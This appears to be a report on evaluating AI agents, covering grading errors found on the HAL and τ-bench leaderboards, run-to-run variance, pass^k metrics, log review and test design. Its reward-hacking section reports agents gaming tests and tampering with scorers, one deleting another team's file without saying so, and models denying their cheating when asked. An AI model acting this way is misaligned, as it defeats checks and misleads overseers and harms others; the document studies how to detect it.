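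Those 11 runs still count as failures because they left the lab no result to use. But they need a different fix from wrong fits, so the lab should find out whether the model stopped early, ran out of time or saved the file in the wrong place before working on better curve fitting. The grader should at least record "no file" and "wrong fit" as separate results, which takes one more line of code. The example uses eight artificial spectra, so it can't show how well gpt-oss-120b would do on real samples.

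### Four silent errors on public leaderboards

A sound grading rule helps only if the software applies it. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed parts of two public leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the τ²-bench leaderboard, from their published records, without running any agents. The 2025 checklist audit had examined whether benchmarks have good rules. Liu took the rules as given, checked whether the code had followed them, and found four errors. None of the errors stopped the software, and the resulting numbers all looked plausible.

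#### Runs that never reached the grader

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two agent harnesses: Tool-Calling, which suits this benchmark, and HAL's own Generalist. Liu looked at the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. Taken alone, these scores suggest that a general-purpose harness greatly reduces accuracy.

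τ-bench's code grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent hands the customer to a person, or when the simulated user answers a message with the stop signal. The Generalist usually finished its work, sent a closing message and quit without waiting for an answer. The grader then never compared the databases, and HAL stored the run as a failure. The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes, as Liu calls the runs, and in only 51% of the Generalist's.

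Liu replayed the agent's own actions in the ungraded runs and applied τ-bench's rule to the result. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap with Tool-Calling. With o4-mini, for example, it rose from 18% to 38%, compared with 41% in Tool-Calling.

The corrected tie needs careful interpretation because most of the gain comes from tasks in which a correct run only reads the database. τ-bench passes those tasks whenever the database is unchanged, and an idle agent scores 38% under that rule. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist rose by less, from 28% to 33%, but the evidence is stronger because in 23 runs the agent had made the required change and still got a zero. The Generalist also remained behind with seven of the nine models, mostly by margins too small to be meaningful. The audit therefore removes the evidence for a large penalty but doesn't prove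 that the two harnesses are equally good.

Liu proposes publishing the share of runs that the grader reached and counting the others separately. A score of 30% with a note that the grader reached 51% of runs would have made most readers ask why.

#### Costs counted twice

HAL records model calls with tracing software, which logs each layer of a program. When an agent calls a model through a wrapper, the log contains one entry for the wrapper and a nested entry for the call to the provider. Both list the same response and tokens. HAL added up every entry, so it counted the cost of these calls twice.

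The error affected only some runs, because not every combination of harness and provider creates the second entry. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the real token count and 46 had the correct one. Tool-Calling with Claude Opus 4.1 at a high reasoning setting was listed at $149.98, but its true cost was $74.99. Because only some costs were doubled, the cheaper of two agents can look like the more expensive one. HAL's airline costs of $10.73 for DeepSeek V3 and $180.49 for Claude Opus 4.1 may also contain this error, and if only one of them does, the ratio between them is wrong.

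Adding up only the outermost entries fixes this. Liu also suggests printing the ratio of the total for all entries to the total for the outermost ones, since a ratio of exactly two is an obvious sign of double counting.

#### The grader's actions in the agent's record

τ-bench's grader determines the correct final database by resetting the data and carrying out the reference solution. It does this with the same function that executes the agent's actions, and that function adds every action to a list. HAL saved this list as the agent's actions, even though it also included those from the reference solution.

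Liu found that 68% of 2,334 airline records contained actions taken by the grader rather than the agent. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed a complete correct solution. Replaying the recorded actions reproduced the recorded grade in 70% of the longer tasks, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. Anyone who used these records to study agent behavior or train a model was therefore partly using the grader's solutions.

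Deleting the end of each record doesn't always remove the grader's actions. In some Generalist runs they are in the middle, because the harness sent its closing message after grading. Liu first checked only the ends and missed 73 of these runs. The better solution is for the software to label each action with its source (the agent, the simulated user or the grader) when recording it.

#### Old runs under new grading code

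τ²-bench lets users re-grade saved runs with newer code so that old and new results stay comparable. Liu re-graded files with four versions of the software, and the scores moved for three different reasons.

| Service desk | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | A correction to the grader, announced with a warning | Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | New criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks, listed without a warning | Scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places |
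| Telecom | The software misread the type of run | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The telecom error involves runs in which the agent controls the customer's phone as well as its own tools. The re-grading command recognizes these runs by the agent's name, but four files used a slightly different name, so the software rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools. Every replayed action on the phone failed. Because the code was designed to tolerate such mismatches, it printed warnings but still reported scores, one of which dropped from 99% to 17%.

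Each score should include the versions of the grader and task data. Liu also recommends that any re-grade should list every verdict it changes and stop with an error if too many replayed actions return different results than they did originally. τ²-bench has already published before-and-after results for banking, and since version 2.0.0 it has kept incompatible results on separate pages.

#### The maintainers' response

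Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all of them on their own archive, added notices to the leaderboard, and replied on October 7. The notices say that the costs are too high by varying amounts, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the reference actions from the records. As of November 3, the old numbers and archives were unchanged, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and an outside contributor's fix for the telecom error was still waiting for approval.

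A notice on a website doesn't reach people who have already downloaded the records, so Liu proposes adding a machine-readable correction file to the archive itself.

Two leaderboards are too few to estimate how common such errors are. Liu expects more of them because other evaluations also have a rule for when a run ends, layered logs, a grader that replays solutions, and old results under new code. HAL published enough for an outsider to find the mistakes, which would have been impossible on a leaderboard with private records.

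### Agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

Sometimes the agent causes the false pass by exploiting the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells computer scientist Ion Stoica's example of a coding agent that made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed the tests, but it had stopped storing data. Instead, it calculated the answers the tests expected, which worked only because the test data was predictable.

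The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) states that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

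The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

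The differences are big enough to matter when comparing these models on a test with a weak grader, because the models most prone to cheating would gain the most. But each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so 4% may mean that a model cheats occasionally in all of them, or every time in one and never in the others. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training models on them but prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

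Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Earlier audits of similar tests had found far less cheating, including one that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got some passes by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

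Instructions can also invite cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Testers should therefore keep agents from reading the records of other runs, even if those records contain no correct answers.

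A model that cheats on a harmless test may also misbehave in other situations. Cawley (2026) reports this view of Gray Swan's results in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

Asking an agent what it did is unreliable, and better methods use evidence that the agent doesn't control. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

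- Read a sample of the passes. Testers naturally investigate failures, but a successful cheat looks like a success. Runs that finish unusually fast, or pass tasks that stronger agents fail, deserve attention first.
- Keep a second set of checks that the agent never sees, with different data. Stoica's database would have failed as soon as someone stored an unpredictable value. A large gap between the visible and hidden checks is a sign of cheating, though it can also mean that the visible ones were too narrow.
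- Compare the test files and the grader with clean copies after each run, and grade on a separate machine where possible.
- Test the search itself by planting a few known cheats among the records and counting how many the reviewers or the monitoring model find.

A pass the agent got by cheating should count as a failure, and the tester should publish the rate of cheating beside the success rate. The airline's agent has no test files to tamper with, but if it is scored on how many complaints it closes, it could still score well by closing them without helping anyone. The hidden check is whether the same customers write in again the next day.

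## Running, repeating and reporting the evaluation

Even with a sound grader, an agent rarely gets the same score twice on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times. They tested 12 combinations of model, agent harness and temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

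Even at a temperature of zero, a model's output can vary between runs, partly because of rounding in the hardware. In one pair of runs at zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased a sentence differently. In one run it then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task. A temperature of zero can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to make scores more stable. It is better to keep the temperature the product will use and repeat the runs.

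### The choice of tasks and the luck of each run

A score is uncertain for two reasons. A different but equally reasonable set of tasks might have been easier or harder, and an agent can pass or fail the same task by chance. Miller's formula has a term for each:

*variance of the score* = (*V* + *W* / *K*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *K* is the number of runs per task, and *V* is the variance of the agent's true success rates across tasks. *W* is the average variance within a task. If the agent passes a task with probability *p*, the variance within that task is *p*(1 − *p*). The standard error is the square root of the result, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

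With one run per task, a tester can't separate *V* from *W*, but their sum is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the score. Suppose an agent passes 75% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 89) = 0.046, so the interval is about ±9 points, from 66% to 84%.

Repeating the runs shrinks only *W*. Suppose the airline has 50 tasks, and its agent always passes half of them and passes the other half 60% of the time. *V* is then 0.04 and *W* is 0.12. One run per task gives an interval of ±11.1 points, four runs per task give ±7.3, and no number of runs can bring it below ±5.5. Running 200 different tasks once each would give ±5.5 with the same 200 runs as repeating the 50 tasks four times. New tasks therefore narrow the interval more than the same number of repeats, but they take work to write.

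When a tester runs each of 50 tasks four times, they should average the runs of each task first and calculate the error from the 50 averages. Treating the 200 runs as independent results also gives ±5.5, which overstates the precision. Closely related tasks, such as two versions of one request with the bookings in a different order, cause the same problem. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

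The right interval also depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (on the tasks in the test) from generalized accuracy (on all similar tasks). The interval for benchmark accuracy leaves out *V*, so the airline's four runs per task give ±4.8 points instead of ±7.3. This narrower interval is enough to check whether an update broke anything on the 50 tasks, but a prediction about next month's customers needs the wider one.

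### Comparing two agents

Suppose agent A passes 67 of the 89 tasks and agent B passes 58, a lead of 10 percentage points. If the tester knows only the two totals, the interval for the difference is ±13 points, so the lead could easily be luck.

Comparing the agents task by task gives a much clearer answer. Suppose both agents pass 56 of the tasks and both fail 20. Those 76 tasks don't show which agent is better. Of the other 13, A alone passes 11 and B alone passes 2. The tester subtracts B's result from A's on every task and calculates the standard error of those 89 differences. The interval is now ±8 points, and A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval is narrower because agents tend to find the same tasks hard. This method needs no extra runs, only the results for each task, which is a good reason to publish them.

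Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many rounds each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the typical variation in their tests, detecting a 5-point gain takes 2 rounds, a 2-point gain takes 9, and a 1-point gain takes 36. These numbers apply to a test of 500 tasks, and only to claims about those tasks. Chance affects scores more in a smaller test, so detecting a 2-point gain with 50 similar tasks would take nearly 90 rounds.

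Claims about similar tasks in general are even harder to support. In an example with made-up but plausible variances, Miller shows that an evaluation with 198 tasks can reliably detect a difference of at least 13.2 points if each task is run once, or 7.5 points if each is run ten times. With 50 tasks and the same assumptions, the difference must be at least 26 or 15 points. An airline with 50 tasks can therefore catch a serious drop in quality, but it can't reliably tell which of two agents is better when they are only a few points apart.

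### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. Two measures summarize this:

- pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds.
- pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* runs succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench.

If a task has *n* runs and *c* of them succeed, the standard estimates are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

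averaged over all tasks. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. For a task with 4 successes in 5 runs, there are 10 possible pairs of runs. Six of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

Two agents with the same average can differ a lot in consistency:

| | 80% chance on every task | 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the rest |
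|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998 | 0.987 |
| pass^4 | 0.8⁴ = 0.41 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁴ = 0.56 |

Raising the average success rate to the fourth power gives the right pass^4 only when every task is equally hard. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that otherwise the true value is higher. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^5 would have been 0.5% and its pass@5 88%. The measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%, so it could solve some tasks reliably and others hardly at all.

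pass@*k* suits work where something can check the attempts and keep a good one. A programmer with reliable tests can run a coding agent four times and use whichever version passes. pass^*k* suits services where every attempt reaches a customer. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on programming for business software, runs each task five times and reports pass^5. It leaves out pass@*k* because its intended users don't retry.

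For the airline, the average is still the best estimate of how many customers get the right result, which would be 80% with either agent in the table. But the second agent is more useful, because the airline can send the kinds of request it handles unreliably to staff. Consistency is still a problem for recent models. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of one group of tasks right at least once in three attempts, but only 31% right all three times.

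Readers should check how a team calculated these numbers. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses (*c* / *n*)ᵏ for pass^*k* because the standard estimate is zero for any task with fewer than *k* successes. With 3 successes in 5 runs, (*c* / *n*)ᵏ gives a pass^4 of 0.13, while the standard estimate gives 0. However, (*c* / *n*)ᵏ is too high on average, especially with few runs, though that paper has 20 per task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a worse error, in which software counts a single submission's unit tests as separate runs. One submission that passed 2 of its 5 tests got a pass@5 of 100%.

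### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Cost limits how many times an evaluation can be repeated. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), for example, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and the 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. HAL's evaluation harness can start hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts a test from weeks to hours, and it records every call to a model. To use the harness, an agent needs only a short Python function that accepts a task and returns an answer, so the same agent can run on many benchmarks.

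Even so, most scores come from a single run per task. The team also skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because it would have cost about $20,000. On a 50-task benchmark such as τ-bench's airline tasks, a score of 50% from single runs has a 95% confidence interval of ±14 points, which is wider than many of the gaps between scores on the leaderboard.

HAL also compared four models at lower and higher reasoning settings, which control how much a model writes to itself before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract reports this as reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include ties, and chance alone could produce about the same count. The results show that more reasoning did not reliably help these 2025 models, but they don't show that it hurt them. The high setting gave the Claude models only 4,096 tokens for reasoning,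 so the result may not apply to agents that reason for much longer.

Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. On eight of HAL's nine benchmarks, at least one cheaper agent matched or beat the accuracy of the most expensive one. However, the exact costs are doubtful because of errors in how HAL counted them.

The team then used a tool called Docent to have language models search the logs for particular kinds of behavior. The search showed that an agent supplied with τ-bench had tasks from the test among the worked examples in its prompt. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard the scores. Even with those examples, the agent made expensive mistakes. In one run with Claude Opus 4.1, it charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000.

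On three other benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in 40% to 56% of failed runs. On one of these, SciCode, they also met one in 28% of the runs that at least partly succeeded, so finding an obstacle in a failed run's log doesn't prove that the obstacle caused the failure. People who checked samples of Docent's findings agreed with 87% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark, but did not measure how much Docent had missed.

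### Reading the logs before publishing

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show that reading the logs can substantially change a result. They examined 13 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and found faults in 25 of the tasks. In nine, the recorded answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated user, and eight had database or grading errors. τ-bench's builders had already searched the instructions for ambiguities, so careful writing alone did not prevent these faults.

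Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. But Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing failed tasks raises a score whether or not they are faulty. The case for the higher figure therefore depends on the team's manual check of each task.

On 13 sound tasks in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

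Much of the following advice on reading logs comes from *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and elsewhere.

1. Save everything the agent received and did, plus what the grader received and decided. A reader who can't see the full instructions can't tell whether the agent broke them.
2. Read a random sample of passes and failures. Add the runs most likely to reveal a fault: those that ended near a limit, successes that were suspiciously short, tasks with mixed results across repeats, and easy tasks failed by agents that passed hard ones.
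3. Look for faults in the environment and the grader first, since they can make a capable agent look weak. A model can help with this. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, audited 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15.
4. In each failed run, find the first point where it went wrong and assign a cause from the table below. Later errors often follow from the first.
5. If there are too many logs to read, have a model apply written criteria, and validate its labels in the same way as a judge's verdicts. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals with words such as "sorry" and missed many, because models refuse in so many ways.
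6. Count how often each problem appears in successful runs too. If it is just as common there, it probably isn't the main cause of failure.
7. After repairing a task, rerun it for every agent, including those that passed. If only the grader was wrong, grade all the saved runs again.

| Cause | What the log shows | Airline example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It had the facts and the tools but chose badly | It reads that the ticket is basic economy and switches the flight anyway | Count the failure |
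| Agent harness | The model's choice never took effect, or the model never got a fact it needed | The parser rejects a correct call, or the harness drops the policy from a long conversation | Count it in a claim about the whole agent; fix it and rerun before making a claim about the model |
| Environment | A tool, the database or the simulated user misbehaved | The simulated user gives the wrong booking number | Repair it and rerun |
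| Grader | The work and the verdict don't match | The agent changed the right booking, but the grader never ran | Correct the grader and grade again |

Some failures have more than one cause. If the parser rejects a call with a missing bracket, the model made a mistake, but the harness was also strict. To separate the causes, the tester can change one thing, restart the run from just before the failure, and see whether it succeeds. HAL's team could not afford to do this at scale, so its figures show which problems accompany failure, not which cause it.

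### What benchmark papers leave out

The May 2026 audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi began with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which score to cite. They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on how fully each disclosed five kinds of information, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

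| Information | Eight agent papers | Four static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, task subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Agent harness and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures by type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average over papers | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The static papers introduce question-and-answer tests such as MMLU. The agent papers scored better on describing their harness than they did on average, and without that item their score would fall to 0.36. The table therefore does not support the audit's suggestion that their average is lower than the static papers' partly because only they have to describe a harness. The largest gap is in cost, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because none of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models, while the only static paper with full marks for cost got them for reporting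 the computing used in training.

None of the agent papers identified its environment by a digest, a code calculated from the contents of a container image. Several gave only a name, which a maintainer can later attach to a different image. A provider can also change the model behind a name. HAL's team found that Together AI did this with DeepSeek R1 on the day a new version came out. A report should therefore give the provider and the dates of the runs.

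The averages are rough, and a poorly described test may still have been done carefully. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend having the evaluation harness write the details to a file after every run, so nobody has to reconstruct them later.

### A reporting sheet for the airline

The sheet below adapts the audit's template to include the claim, the repeated runs and their uncertainty. The results are invented. The agent passed all four runs on 28 of the 50 tasks, three runs on 9, two on 5, one on 3 and none on 5.

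| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often Model A, in the airline's agent harness, completes flight changes within policy |
| Not claimed | How often real customers get the right result, or how the agent behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Tasks | All 50 tasks in version 1.4, which staff adapted from past requests |
| Environment | Copy of the booking system, reset before each run; image digest in the log archive |
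| Customer | Simulated by Model B; version and prompt in the archive |
| Model | Model A, version of October 12, 2026, from its developer's own service; temperature 1.0, medium reasoning |
| Agent harness | Version 2.3, with 13 tools; full prompt in the archive |
| Resource budget | 30 actions, 10 minutes and 200,000 tokens per run |
| Grader | Version 1.7: final database, facts the customer needed, and an explicit yes before every change |
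| Control submissions | Reference solutions passed 50 of 50 tasks; an agent that does nothing passed 0 |
| Runs | 4 per task, 200 in total, on November 16 and 17, 2026; 6 others discarded and repeated after the database connection failed |
| Average success | 152 of 200 runs, or 76% |
| 95% interval | ±9.4 points for similar requests; ±4.2 points for these 50 tasks |
| Consistency | pass^4 of 56% (28 of 50 tasks) |
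| Causes of the 48 failures | Model 36, agent harness 7, simulated user 5, grader 0 after corrections to two tasks |
| Passes checked for cheating | 40 read, none found |
| Cost | Agent: 24 million input and 1.2 million output tokens, $90, or $0.59 per successful run; simulated user: $14 |
| Records | Results for each task and all 206 logs, with customers' details removed |

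## Choosing a mix of offline, sandboxed and live tests

The airline's 76% comes from a sandbox with a simulated customer, so it doesn't measure how often real customers get the right result. A trial with real customers would, but it is slow and exposes them to the agent's mistakes. Most teams need several kinds of test, and a good rule is to check for each failure with the cheapest test in which it can happen. An offline test can catch a wrong flight number, but checking whether the agent recovers from a wrong search requires an environment that responds to its actions. An unexpected pop-up on the airline's public website may appear only in a live test, and only a test with real people can show whether they understand the agent's questions.

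| | Offline | Sandboxed | Live | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real screens or conversations, but only those somebody recorded | Real consequences inside a simplified copy | The actual service | Real reactions, though less so when people play a role |
| Repeatability | Same inputs every time | High, if every run starts from the same state | Low, because the service changes | Low, because people differ |
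| Cost | Recording, then a model call per step | Building the copy, then full runs | Full runs, and often human judges | Usually the highest per run |
| Safety | Nothing carries out the agent's actions | Good, if the isolation works | The agent can spend money or affect strangers | Depends on what the agent can reach |
| Recovery from mistakes | Not visible | Visible | Visible | Visible, including how people help |
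| Upkeep | New recordings when the software changes | Updates to the copy and regular reruns of reference solutions | Constant repair of tasks | New participants for each round |
| Claim it supports | The agent picks an accepted next action | It completes these tasks in this copy | It completed these tasks on this service on these dates | People like these could get the job done with it |

### Decision rules

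An offline test is enough on its own when:

- the claim concerns one step with one right answer, such as finding a button or filling in a function call
- a developer wants an early warning that a new version of the same agent has got worse, and will run a fuller test before release
- the aim is to find out which part of an agent is weak.

It is the wrong test when:

- the claim is about finished tasks or recovery from mistakes
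- the agents learned in different ways, since one trained on demonstrations can score well just by copying the demonstrators' habits
- the choice is between settings that change how widely an agent explores, such as whether it writes out its reasoning
- the candidates' scores are close.

For most other comparisons, the airline should test mainly in a sandbox if it can copy its booking system. If the real service has features that the copy lacks, the airline should add a small live test and block or supervise any action it can't undo. It should test with people when the claim is about their understanding or satisfaction, and the best evidence comes from people doing their own work, as in PULSE.

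Sometimes nobody can build a sandboxed copy of the environment, and live runs are too risky. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues used recordings for payment apps. An offline score doesn't measure task success, even when no better test is available, so it has to support a narrower claim.

### Ten agents and 300 tasks

Suppose the airline has ten candidate agents and 300 tasks, and wants to run each agent on each task five times. Testing all ten in the sandbox takes 10 × 300 × 5 = 15,000 runs. If an offline test first cuts the ten to three, the sandbox test takes 3 × 300 × 5 = 4,500 runs.

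At the average of about $1.84 per run on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), the full test costs $27,600 and the staged one $8,280.

The offline test adds to the second figure because the model still has to read and answer every recorded step. One pass through 100 recorded tasks could use nearly as many tokens as 100 sandbox runs. For ten agents, that could add up to $1,840.

The price is only illustrative, because HAL's records count some costs twice. Liu found doubled costs in 44 of the 94 leaderboard entries that could be matched to logs. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) recalculated HAL's costs from token counts at standard prices in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*. The median entry's listed cost was about right, but one entry's was 11.7 times the recalculated cost.

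Current agents can also cost much more. Cursor lists average costs of $3.07 to $48.11 per task for the top ten entries on CursorBench 4.1, its test of coding agents. At the top entry's average of $10.67 per task, the airline's two designs would cost about $160,000 and $48,000. Before the cost of screening, the second design saves 70% at any price if the three remaining agents cost as much per run as the other seven. It saves less if the best agents are also the most expensive.

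### How often screening discards the best agent

Suppose that offline and interactive scores are jointly normal across the candidates, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and rise together along a straight line, with some scatter. If their correlation is *r*, the two tests put two randomly chosen candidates in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

The reasoning takes four steps.

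1. Subtract one candidate's two scores from the other's. The offline and interactive differences are also jointly normal, with an average of zero and the same correlation *r*. The tests agree when both differences have the same sign.
2. After rescaling, call the offline difference *X* and write the interactive one as *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)·*Z*, where *X* and *Z* are independent standard normal variables. On a graph, the point (*X*, *Z*) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the center.
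3. The offline difference is positive in half of all directions. The interactive difference is also positive in half of them, but that half is rotated by the angle arccos(*r*). The signs differ in two wedges of that angle, which together make up arccos(*r*)/π of the circle.
4. The chance of agreement is therefore 1 − arccos(*r*)/π, which equals the formula above.

The table applies this to the three correlations that Yang and colleagues measured between offline and interactive scores. The last three columns show the chance of agreement when the candidates' offline scores differ by a given number of standard deviations of those scores.

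| Correlation | Two random candidates | 0.2 apart | 1 apart | 2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 72% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| 0.76 | 77% | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.89 | 85% | 61% | 92% | Over 99% |

If two candidates' offline scores differ by *d* standard deviations, the chance that the higher scorer also does better in interactive tests is Φ(*rd* / √(2(1 − *r*²))), where *r* is the correlation between offline and interactive scores and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The offline ranking is less reliable for close candidates because a small offline gap predicts only a small interactive gap, while the scatter stays the same size. If the offline scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, a candidate with a 1.6-point lead has only about a 57% chance of doing better in interactive tests, even with a correlation of 0.76.

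The airline cares most about having the best of its ten agents among the three it keeps. Under the same assumptions and a correlation of 0.76, this happens about four times in five. If it keeps five agents, the chance is better than nine in ten, but the sandbox test grows to 7,500 runs and costs $13,800. Discarding the best agent matters less if one of those kept is nearly as good.

The six models that Qu and colleagues compared allow a rough check of the formula. The correlation between their offline and AndroidWorld scores was 0.69, so the formula predicts that the two tests will rank 74% of pairs in the same order. They did so for 11 of 15 pairs, or 73%. The three best models in AndroidWorld were within 1.1 points of each other, and the tests agreed on the order of only one of the three pairs among them. But those three also had the highest offline scores, so using the offline test to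 narrow six models to three would have kept the right ones.

*DigiData* (2025) compared rankings of phone agents by step accuracy with rankings by human judgment of whole tasks. The Kendall correlation was 0.72, which means the two rankings put 86% of pairs in the same order if there are no ties ((0.72 + 1) / 2 = 0.86). The paper still calls rankings by step accuracy generally unreliable, and rankings by models that judged whole runs matched the human ranking better.

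Yang and colleagues compared only versions of related models, so the airline's ten agents may be harder to screen than the table suggests if they come from different companies.

### Screening in the sandbox

Once the sandbox exists, the airline can also use it for screening. In successive halving, a tester gives every candidate a small share of the budget, drops the worse half, and spends more on each remaining candidate. The airline could run ten agents once on each of 60 tasks, keep five, and run those once on each of another 120 tasks to choose three. This takes 1,200 runs and costs about $2,200, not much more than the offline screen might cost.

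In the first round, an agent with a true success rate of 60% would beat one with 50% about 87% of the time. This method doesn't depend on how well recordings predict task success, so offline screening makes most sense when the sandbox isn't ready, or when runs are slow or scarce, as they are on real phones. Final scores should come only from new runs, because agents pass a screen partly by luck.

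Srinivasan and Menzies tested successive halving by replaying HAL's records. The target was to choose an agent within a spending limit whose accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of the best affordable agent. Running 34 agents on 48 SWE-bench tasks cost $5,399.89 at their standard prices. With $353.62, or 6.6% of that, the method met its target about 80% of the time.

That target is easy to meet on a small test, since 40% of agent pairs were statistically indistinguishable. Even an agent 14.6 points behind the leader could not be distinguished from it on accuracy. With 25% of the full budget, the method chose the highest-scoring agent only 60.5% of the time, although its choices averaged just 1.4 points below the top score. The method was also given the cost of each run in advance, which a real tester would not know.

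*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. Tasks that all agents pass or all agents fail can't affect the ranking. On τ-bench's airline tasks, this method cut the test from 50 tasks to 28, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of about 0.95 with those from the full test. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the full score includes the same runs on those 28 tasks.

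The method needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and it preserves the ranking of agents but not their success rates. It can also underestimate an agent's cost. In Srinivasan and Menzies's data, an attempt at one of the hardest SWE-bench tasks cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for a task of medium difficulty.

### What teams do in practice

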